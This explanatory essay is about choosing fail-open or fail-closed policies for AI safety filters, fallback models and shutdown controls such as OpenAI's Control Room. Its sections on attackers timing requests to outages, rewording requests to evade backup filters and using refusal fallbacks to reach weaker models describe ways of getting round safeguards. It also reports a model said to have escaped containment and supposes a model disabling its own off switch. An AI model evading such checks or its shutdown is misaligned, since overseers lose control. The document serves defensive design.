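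In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems, including "fail-safe defaults", which says a system should refuse access unless it has a positive reason to grant it. Massacci reprints their reasoning, which is mostly about noticing mistakes, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to turn away people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let the wrong people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

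A safety filter is a mechanism of the second kind, since it blocks requests it recognises as harmful and lets everything else through. Failing closed brings it closer to the principle during an outage, but when the filter is working, it still lets through any harmful request it doesn't recognise.

More recent guidance treats failing open as a fault in its own right. OWASP, a nonprofit, publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, and in 2025 it added "mishandling of exceptional conditions" in tenth place. According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide to the release candidate, the category groups 24 types of weakness, including fail-open behaviour. People used to dismiss many of them as matters of code quality. A filter that allows a request because its error routine carried on after a timeout fits the category well. The list gives less guidance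 on operators who choose to fail open after weighing the harm an outage would cause.

Microsoft has proposed a similar priority for the models themselves. Under a draft code of conduct it published in September 2026, its models would never resist correction or shutdown and would treat any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). A model that could finish a job only by breaking a rule would therefore have to leave the job unfinished. The draft doesn't yet affect any model. Microsoft planned to revise it after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027 (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

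The draft covers what a model does, not what the surrounding software does when a filter is down. Microsoft's Azure filter fails open. This doesn't contradict the draft, but it means that a model that follows its rules perfectly would still run without its filter during an Azure outage.

### The case for failing open

Massacci argues that "deny access" was a safe default in 1975 because Saltzer and Schroeder assumed, without stating it, that systems existed to give people information. If such a system wrongly refuses a request, the user has the same information as before, so nothing is worse. Software now also controls physical things, and refusing someone control of a machine can be dangerous.

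One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. A flood of hostile traffic cut its internet connection but did not directly affect the heaters. The heaters rebooted to restore the connection, and because it was still down, they kept rebooting until the heating shut off. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. Massacci points out that it could have been worse if the software had also blocked manual access.

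His other example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. Faulty sensors gave wrong readings to the aircraft's anti-stall software, the pilots tried to override it, and the software put the plane into a dive. Massacci compares this to a computer denying a request for administrator rights. But a remote override meant for an expert pilot could also help a hijacker, so he doesn't conclude that such systems should always accept an override.

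Operators of large networks make a less dramatic version of the same argument. When a quota check or bot detector fails, they can either let in some traffic it would have blocked or take thousands of companies offline. Google and Cloudflare both decided that the outage was worse.

AI services fall on both sides of Massacci's distinction. A chatbot that refuses a question leaves the user no worse informed, although she may have needed the answer urgently. An agent is closer to the heating system. If its reviewer fails after the agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database, stopping may leave both databases unusable.

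### Setting the policy by severity

Common engineering advice is to fail closed only where a missed check could do serious damage, rather than apply one policy everywhere. OpenAI, for example, tells developers to fail closed for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. An operator could also vary the policy within one product, letting an assistant summarise documents but not send email when its filter is unavailable.

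*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) uses a shop's emergency exit to explain fail-safe defaults. People inside can leave through it in an emergency, but nobody outside can use it to get in. A safety layer can likewise be open to one group and closed to another.

Deciding when a layer should fail open or closed is harder. Massacci cites a 2011 catalogue in which the US Department of Homeland Security tells organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, such as fail open or fail closed, but doesn't explain how.

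### A rule for choosing

A simple model helps. Suppose a filter is down and requests keep arriving. Four quantities matter:

- q is the share of requests that are harmful while the filter is down.
- m is the share of those harmful requests that the model would answer.
- H is the average harm done by one such answer.
- B is the value of serving one ordinary request.

If the filter fails open, the expected harm per request is q·m·H. If it fails closed, there is no such harm, but the service loses the value of its ordinary requests, which is (1 − q)·B per request. Failing open therefore costs less when

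q·m·H < (1 − q)·B,

which can be rearranged as

H/B < (1 − q) / (q·m).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, T. If T is 1,000, failing open is better as long as a harmful answer does less than 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary answer does good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 10 million requests a day and its filter is down 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. About 10,000 requests a day then arrive unfiltered. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the model would answer half of those, failing open produces 0.05 harmful answers a day, or one every 20 days. Failing closed would block about 200,000 ordinary requests for each harmful answer it prevented, so the break-even ratio of damage per harmful answer to value per ordinary request is about 200,000. If an ordinary request is worth one cent, failing open is cheaper unless a harmful answer does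 more than about $2,000 of damage on average.

Now suppose that attackers cause the outage, or notice it and send their requests while it lasts. If q rises to one in 100 and nothing else changes, 10,000 requests produce 50 harmful answers. The break-even ratio falls to 198, so failing open stops being worthwhile once a harmful answer does more than about $1.98 of damage.

The table gives the break-even ratio for other values, including a model that answers only a tenth of the harmful requests it receives.

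| Share of requests that are harmful (q) | Model answers half of them | Model answers a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 100 | 198 | 990 |

Real models differ by at least this much, judging by GPT-4o and Mixtral in the router tests described earlier. An operator who puts a less careful model behind the same filter should therefore reconsider whether the filter fails open or closed.

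Google's quota check is an easy case. If answering an over-quota request does about as much harm as answering a legitimate one does good, and the server would always answer it, then H = B and m = 1. Failing open is then the better choice as long as fewer than half of all requests are over quota. An authorisation check protects customers' private data, so H is far larger, and the same rule would usually favour failing closed.

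The operator can also apply the rule without estimating H. If q is the same during an outage as at other times, failing open makes sense only for a service that the operator would run permanently without the filter. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, and rarely blocks anything else. The service is then worth running at harm ratios up to about 10T with the filter, but only up to T without it. A service with a ratio between T and 10T should therefore fail closed. Above 10T, the service isn't worth running even with the filter.

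### Attackers choose the moment

Operators can easily get q wrong because the natural way to estimate it is to count how many requests the filter flags in normal traffic. If attackers can cause outages, the traffic during an outage isn't a random sample of the day's traffic. Langley made the same objection to browsers' revocation checks.

A few exploited outages can account for most of the average q. Suppose that in 99 outages out of 100, one request in 100,000 is harmful, and in the other, attackers raise the share to one in 100. If the outages are equal in size, the average q is about 1.1 in 10,000, which is 11 times the ordinary rate, and about 91% of the harmful requests arrive in the exploited outage. With m at one half, the break-even ratio drops from 200,000 to about 18,000. Even if attackers exploit only one outage in 1,000, the ratio falls to about 100,000.

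The filter also can't count harmful requests while it is down, so an operator who fails open can't measure q directly when it matters most. The operator can save the unfiltered requests and screen them after the filter recovers. This doesn't undo any harm, but it lets the operator measure q afterwards instead of guessing. If privacy rules or promises to customers prevent the operator from storing the text, the operator can't check later whether failing open was the right choice.

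### What the rule leaves out

The choice between failing open and failing closed can change the number of outages, which the rule treats as fixed. People who want forbidden answers have a reason to break a filter that fails open, and people who want to take the service down have a reason to break one that fails closed. If a saboteur could increase the filter's downtime from 0.1% to 1% because it fails closed, the cost of failing closed in the example would rise from about $100 to about $1,000 a day. An operator should consider which kind of attack is more likely.

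H is an average, which is a poor guide when most harmful answers do little damage and a rare one is catastrophic. A biology filter may block thousands of harmless requests. The few dangerous ones determine almost all of H, and nobody has good data on them. The case for failing closed on such subjects doesn't depend on a precise estimate of H, because any plausible chance of a very large harm outweighs some lost requests at a cent each.

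B also varies with the length of the outage and the urgency of the request. Many users can retry after a minute and lose almost nothing, so a short outage does less harm per request than a long one, but a person asking whether to call an ambulance can't wait. The operator could use a different B for each product, though it usually can't tell which individual requests are urgent without a classifier.

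The rule also adds together losses that fall on different people. The operator loses the revenue from refused requests, while much of the harm from a forbidden answer falls on strangers. An operator that bears only 1% of the harm and considers only its own losses will keep failing open until the harm ratio is 100 times the true break-even point. This is a reason not to leave the policy entirely to the team responsible for keeping the service up.

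Some policies don't allow this kind of weighing. Microsoft's draft doesn't let a model break a rule, however valuable the task is. A fixed rule will sometimes give a worse result than a calculation based on good numbers. But it doesn't depend on an estimate of q, and nobody can argue it away during an outage, when people can see the harm from staying closed but not the harm from opening.

### Choices in between

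An operator can often choose an option between failing fully open and failing fully closed. Each intermediate option gives up part of B to avoid part of H.

**Queueing.** The service holds requests until the filter returns, then screens them. This is as safe as failing closed and delays requests instead of refusing them, so it suits overnight jobs much better than conversations. The wait depends on the filter's spare capacity. If the filter can process 25% more requests than normally arrive, the backlog takes four times as long to clear as the outage lasted. In the example, an 86-second outage leaves a queue of 10,000 requests that clears in just under six minutes, but the queue from a one-hour outage takes four hours. With only 10% spare capacity, it would take ten hours. Many users will have given up by then, so it makes sense to discard requests after a set time. An attacker who can add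 requests to the queue can also make other users wait longer.

In read-only operation, an agent can keep reading files and answering questions but can't change anything until its reviewer is back. This prevents the damage that is hardest to reverse. The agent could still leak a private file by sending it to an outside server, so outgoing connections need to stop as well. The operator also has to decide what happens to a change already under way. Finishing or reversing the current step will often be safer than freezing it.

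During an outage, an operator can keep a narrower set of tasks running. A bank's assistant, for example, could go on giving opening hours and branch addresses from prepared answers while refusing free-form questions. This is the permission-based design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, in which the assistant refuses anything the operator forgot to list. The operator can apply the decision rule to each group of requests separately and keep open only the groups in which H/B is below the break-even ratio.

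How the operator separates the groups matters a lot. If software sorts requests by their wording, an attacker can disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. It is harder to fake a verified account or to use a tool that the operator has disconnected.

**A simpler backup filter.** Pattern matching or a small classifier can take over while the main filter is down. Let c be the share of harmful requests that the backup catches, out of those the model would answer, and f the share of ordinary requests that it blocks by mistake. The expected cost per request is

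(1 − c)·q·m·H + f·(1 − q)·B.

Comparing this with the cost of failing open and of failing closed shows that the backup is the best of the three when H/B lies between

(f/c)·T and ((1 − f)/(1 − c))·T.

If the backup catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10% of ordinary ones, using it is better than failing fully open or fully closed at harm ratios from about 0.14T to 3T. With q at one in 100 and m at one half, those ratios run from about 28 to 594. Without a backup, the operator would switch from open to closed at 198. So even a fairly crude filter is worth having across a wide range of cases.

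The advantage disappears if attackers learn to avoid the backup. Suppose they reword their requests until the backup catches only 10% of them, the same share of ordinary requests that it blocks by mistake. Both ends of the range then equal T, and the backup is no better than blocking requests at random. Simple filters are usually easier to evade than complex ones, so operators should measure c on requests written to get past the backup rather than on a standard test set.

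The backup also has to survive whatever broke the main filter. A second classifier that uses the same provider, access key or servers will often fail at the same time.

### Asking a person instead

Handing the decision to a person can be a safe choice for a few important actions, but it doesn't scale to a whole service. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per request, the 10,000 requests in the example would take about 83 hours to review, even though the outage lasted less than a minute and a half. Waymo's remote workers fell behind in a similar way.

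Evidence suggests that people often don't review safety warnings and permission requests carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns clinicians about risky prescriptions and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the safety alerts.

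Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and many drug alerts concern trivial risks, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the actions it examined in the snapshot described earlier. The important thing is which requests the reviewer rejects. If a person approves 93% of 10,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful, the 700 rejections could include all the harmful actions or none of them. Rejecting at random would catch about seven. An operator can test a reviewer by mixing known harmful actions with the real ones, in a setting where the test actions can't do damage, and counting how many the reviewer stops.

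Results are likely to be worse in an outage, when people who are out of practice have to make many decisions at once. They are also likely to assume that the next request is harmless like the ones before it, even though an attacker may have planned a harmful one for that moment.

It also matters who gives the approval. A developer can sensibly approve her own agent's actions if the danger is planted text or an honest mistake, because she would suffer the harm. But if the filter exists to stop users from getting forbidden help, asking the user to approve the request is the same as failing open, so the reviewer has to work for the operator.

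Human review can time out like any other check, so the operator still needs a policy for when nobody replies. If an action is hard to reverse, the sensible policy is to leave it blocked, as Claude Code does in unattended runs. If the action went ahead after a delay, an attacker could get it through by waiting until the reviewer is asleep.

### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. The systems must also withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to stop it in a safe state and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

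The articles don't specify whether a safety layer should fail open or closed. A hospital and a bank could choose opposite policies and both comply, if each could show that its choice suited the risk. The articles apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, so they don't automatically cover the filter on a general chatbot.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules. Under the agreement, the rules apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

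The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that organisations show that a system can fail safely, especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and that they make someone responsible for switching it off if it behaves in unintended ways. It leaves them to work out what failing safely means for each system. Massacci had already criticised NIST's older guidance on industrial control systems for a similar gap. That guidance covered access restrictions in detail but included little about fail-safe procedures beyond recommending that they exist.

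## How can a fallback be built so that an attacker cannot force it?

An operator can limit what an attacker gains from forcing a filter to fail, whichever way it fails. The operator can stop the attacker from choosing the mode, as the repairs to TLS do, or use a fallback that is useless to the attacker, such as a refusal. The TLS repairs need adapting for AI services because they mostly rely on two honest parties checking each other.

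### A minimum for every fallback

An attacker who tampers with a connection can't force a browser to use SSL 3.0 if the browser has it disabled. Similarly, an AI service can set a minimum level of protection for every model that might handle a request.

Developers can look up each Anthropic model's permitted fallback models through the API, in a field called allowed_fallback_models. When the feature began in June 2026, Bricken and colleagues described only one possible switch, from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

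Before running a request, Anthropic's API checks that every fallback model the developer chose supports the features the request uses, and it rejects the request if one doesn't. The developer therefore discovers the problem on the first request instead of on the first refusal, which might come months later.

The API also lets developers set their own minimum, but only for images. A developer can mark an image so that the API returns an error instead of shrinking it. Anthropic's default fallback then skips any model that would have to shrink the image. A provider could use the same mechanism for safety as well as image quality. For example, a developer might mark a request as needing a biology filter, and the API would skip any fallback model without one.

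Efforts to preserve compatibility can weaken such minimums. One reasoning setting works only on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the June version of the fallback feature, a request with this setting failed immediately if it named Sonnet 5 as the fallback, unless the developer chose a different setting for Sonnet 5. In the July version, the API accepts the request and runs Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched off. This is convenient and probably harmless, but browser makers also wanted compatibility when they introduced the retries that POODLE exploited.

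Either end of a TLS connection can enforce a minimum level of security on its own, but in an AI service only the provider can be relied on to want one enforced.

### Keeping the attacker's text out of the decision

TLS 1.3 protects the choice of mode by signing the messages that led to it. A signature wouldn't stop a hostile user of an AI service, because nobody has altered his prompt. The provider can instead base some decisions on facts that a prompt can't change, such as whether the account belongs to a verified security team or which tools the operator has connected.

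Other decisions have to depend on the text, since a filter can't judge a request without reading it. A sensible rule for these decisions is that text from users or outsiders can make the treatment stricter but never looser. For example, mentioning viruses could add a check, but no wording could remove one. RerouteGuard tries to detect tampered requests, whereas this rule would make tampering less useful even when it goes undetected.

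Existing refusal fallbacks follow the rule only partly. Wording that triggers Fable's filter leads to a less capable model that may answer more, and wording that triggers OpenAI's additional check can lead to GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't have that check.

The decision to skip a check should also apply to only one request. Anthropic advises developers to configure fallback on each request instead of relying on a shared setting, which can become outdated. The advice is meant to ensure that refused requests reach their fallback, but it suits safety filters too. The circuit breaker in cdot65's software is a shared setting, so one user's failures affect everyone.

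A browser using TLS can mark a retry so that the server knows an earlier attempt failed. Anthropic's API does something similar for billing. A model that takes over a conversation has to process it from the beginning, which normally costs extra, so some refusals come with a token that refunds the difference. According to Bricken and colleagues, the June version of the token worked only on Opus 4.8, for five minutes, and within the same organisation and workspace. The instructions, messages and tools also had to be identical to those in the refused request, so nobody could use the token with a different prompt.

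A provider could also use such a token for security. The token would mark a request as one that another filter had already declined in exactly that form, so the fallback model's filter could apply a lower threshold for blocking it. The lower threshold would also block more of the innocent users whom the fallback is supposed to help. And the method would work only for retries that the provider runs itself, since a user who resends the request by hand can leave the token out.

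### A reliable record of which model answered

Each response from Anthropic's API lists every attempt to answer the request, with the model that made it and the tokens it used. Anthropic bills from the same list, so both the company and its customers have a financial reason to notice mistakes in it.

Developers who want accurate logs need to read the list of attempts, because the other signs of a switch are less dependable. In June, if a filter declined a streamed request before any output, the stream began with the fallback model's answer and contained no fallback event. Anthropic has since added a marker for this case. But when the switch happens partway through an answer, the start of the stream has already named the original model, so software that reads only the start will log the wrong one. Later messages that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, because no model declined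 them.

The API also checks part of this record when a developer sends the conversation back for the next turn. It rejects a conversation that includes reasoning from both models if someone has moved or deleted the marker between them.

A TLS client can compare its record of the handshake with the server's, but an AI customer has only the provider's account of which model ran, unless the provider installs the special hardware described earlier. That account also does little to stop a hostile user, so it is useful mainly to developers, evaluators and the provider's investigators.

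### Removing old fallbacks

Retiring old versions of TLS took years, partly because so many separate operators had to act, but an AI provider can change a fallback for many customers at once. If a developer chooses Anthropic's default setting, Anthropic can replace the fallback model without the developer changing any code.

Developers who name their own fallback keep it until they edit their code. A program based on the June instructions still sends flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8, although the default is now Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is the less capable model, so keeping it is unlikely to be dangerous. But a provider could later find that a model some developers have named is unsafe as a fallback. It could then remove that model from the list of permitted fallbacks and still let customers use it directly, which would cause less disruption than retiring it.

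### Charging for refusals

An attacker searching for wording that gets past a filter may need thousands of attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that arrived before any output. By September, it charged the normal price for such refusals in three categories: biology, the development of competing models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. All refusals, including free ones, count towards the customer's rate limit.

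The charge is small for short prompts. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation has 412 input tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the typical price that Elbakoury and colleagues gave for the most capable models, it would cost about a fifth of a cent, and 10,000 such attempts would cost about $21. The same number of attempts with 100,000 tokens each would cost $5,000. The charge should discourage people who hide requests in long documents much more than people who send short prompts, though an attacker using a stolen access key wouldn't pay it at all.

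Rate limits and account bans are probably more effective against short prompts. Charging more for refusals would deter attackers more, but honest customers whose requests trigger the filter would also pay more.

### Simplex: making the fallback the safest part

The fallbacks discussed so far are the weak part of the system, and the designer tries to keep attackers from reaching them. In the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, the fallback is the strongest part. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

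Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, but engineers have proved it correct. The other is fast and too complicated to verify. The system combines them as follows:

1. The fast program works on the list through a small verified component, which lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any.
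2. A timer runs while it works, set according to the speed its makers promised.
3. If the program finishes in time, the verified component goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If so, the system returns it.
4. If the program is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is correct whatever the fast program does. Someone who sabotaged that program could slow the system, but the delay would never exceed the time limit plus the time the slow program needs.

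An aircraft or robot usually can't check whether a command is correct in this way, because there may be no right answer to compare it with. Simplex instead checks where the command would lead. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine stable. If the machine is in state x and the complex controller issues command u, let f(x, u) be the state that would follow. The system accepts the command only if

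f(x, u) ∈ R.

The system accepts a command from the complex controller only if it predicts that the machine's next state, given by f, will be in R, the set of states in which the simple controller can keep the machine. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. A machine that starts in R stays there, because accepted commands lead to states in R and the simple controller never leaves it. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it holds even if that controller is faulty or hostile. It requires engineers to predict f accurately and to know the boundaries of R.

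Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years and which engineers understood well. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the older rules can handle. Sha gives no figures on how often the second controller has taken over or how well it performed.

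Another of Sha's examples is closer to an AI service. After surgery, a patient may be allowed to press a button for more morphine. Engineers can't verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The same is true of an AI service and its users, but the pump is much easier to make safe because a simple device can limit the dose.

### Why a language model can't be the simple controller

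Engineers trusted the 747's rules as a fallback for the 777's software because the rules were simple and well understood. Using an older language model as a fallback for a newer one may look similar, but the older model is neither simple nor well understood. A long record of ordinary use is also weaker evidence when people are deliberately searching for inputs that make the system fail.

To verify a component, engineers need an exact statement of what it must do. For example, "the list is in order" is exact, and a program can check it quickly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless answer. In practice, a safety filter judges whether an answer is harmless, and the filter is another model that nobody has proved correct.

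OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes making structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before certain training runs continue. This standard is less demanding than a mathematical proof, but OpenAI still calls such safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

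A fixed refusal, a few lines of code that return the same message whatever the user wrote, can serve as the verified component. It doesn't use the complex model's output, so it meets one of Sha's conditions, that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one. Opus 4.8 doesn't meet this condition when it continues an answer that Fable began.

Halting is also simple enough to verify, but it isn't always safe for an agent, as in the case of the half-moved company database. One remedy, based on Simplex, is to allow only actions after which a halt would still be safe. An agent could copy all the records to the new database and check them before deleting any originals, so it could stop at any point without losing data. Ordinary software could enforce this by refusing deletions until a complete copy exists, without judging the agent's intentions.

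### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's fallback for its own research is to halt the work. In September 2026, its monitoring raised an alert about a training run, but the expected automatic shutdown didn't happen. A person stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

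1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

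The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the system doesn't have to check every request again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Browsers that store lists of revoked certificates make the same compromise, because they may trust a certificate for a while after its issuer has revoked it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes these controls as part of a wider plan that relies on containment during research and several other protections after release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the halt takes effect in the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

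OpenAI built Control Room to fail closed, so model output stops if the service goes down. 凤凰网 reports that output also stops if someone switches Control Room off or tampers with it. Requests then fail until the service returns. A server that loses its connection to Control Room would presumably also stop once its stored permissions expired, because it couldn't get new ones.

An attacker who forced this fallback, or a model that tried to disable its own off switch, would only stop the work. But one broken component can also stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. A company can accept that more easily for its own experiments than for a product with a billion users, and OpenAI runs its customer services on a separate setup with its own procedures for taking models offline.

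### Spare capacity

An attacker can't overload a filter if the service never accepts more requests than the filter can check. Extra requests then wait or fail before they reach a model. A flood of requests would still shut out honest users unless the service also limited how many requests each account could send, but it wouldn't produce unchecked answers.

When a reviewer reasons before it decides, planted text like that of Zhou and colleagues can make one request use as much capacity as dozens, so limiting the number of requests isn't enough. A limit on each account's share of the reviewer's computing time would be more useful.

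The fallback model needs spare capacity too. Anthropic tells developers to set the fallback model's rate limits according to the number of refusals they expect. That number can understate the load because sticky routing keeps a conversation on the fallback model after a refusal. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations an hour, each with 20 messages, and 5% of them trigger the filter at the eleventh message. There are only 50 refusals, but the fallback model has to answer 500 messages.

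### Alarms on the rate of fallback

Since refusals don't show up as errors, Anthropic recommends counting refusals separately from answers by fallback models, and setting an alarm on the gap between the two counts. A growing gap means refused requests aren't getting answers.

Sticky routing can hide this gap. Suppose 40 of 100 refused requests get no answer, so the fallback model answers only 60. If it also answers 40 later messages in those conversations, both counts are 100 and the alarm does not go off. The developer should therefore exclude those later messages from the comparison.

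To find attackers, an operator needs to monitor how often requests trigger a fallback. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests an hour normally do. The hourly count will usually be between about 80 and 120, so an alarm set at 130 would seldom go off by chance and would catch a large attack. It would probably miss a single user who triggered 20 fallbacks. Counting fallbacks for each account would expose that user, because someone who sends 100 requests would normally trigger about one.

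Per-account counts also have limitations. An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, and an honest biologist may trigger the filter repeatedly. A high count is a better reason to review an account than to suspend it automatically.

A sudden fall in refusals should also trigger an alarm. A filter that has failed open flags nothing, so a chart of blocked requests will look unusually good.

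### Testing the fallback on purpose

Fallback code runs rarely, so it can be broken for a long time before anyone finds out. In September, OpenAI discovered that a shutdown was missing only when it needed to use it. An operator can find such faults earlier by causing failures deliberately, preferably on a copy of the service or a small share of harmless traffic.

A useful way to test a safety filter is to disconnect it, slow it down, revoke its access key and make it return unreadable replies, one fault at a time. After each fault, testers would check what happened to the request, what the logs recorded and whether an alarm went off. The faults need separate tests because some products, such as Fiddler's connector, respond differently to different faults.

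The benefit of frequent testing is easy to estimate. Suppose that changes to the software break the fallback λ times a year on average, and that the operator tests it every T years and repairs whatever is broken. A fault then goes unnoticed for about T/2 on average, so the fallback is broken for a fraction of the time of roughly

λT/2,

as long as this is small. With two breakages a year, monthly tests leave the fallback broken about 8% of the time, and daily tests about 0.3%. The estimate assumes that the test detects every fault, so a test that only disconnects the filter would miss a fault that appears when the filter is slow.

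Operators should test deliberate evasion as well as faults, because attackers don't have to wait for a fault. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment. This tests whether the barriers hold, but not whether the shutdown works after a barrier has failed.

The return from fallback to normal operation needs testing too. In an outage that OpenAI described on its status page, a protective circuit breaker paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models, while other automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many of the programs that serve models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. A safety filter that returns after an outage could face a similar rush of waiting requests and fail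 again, although this outage involved only capacity.
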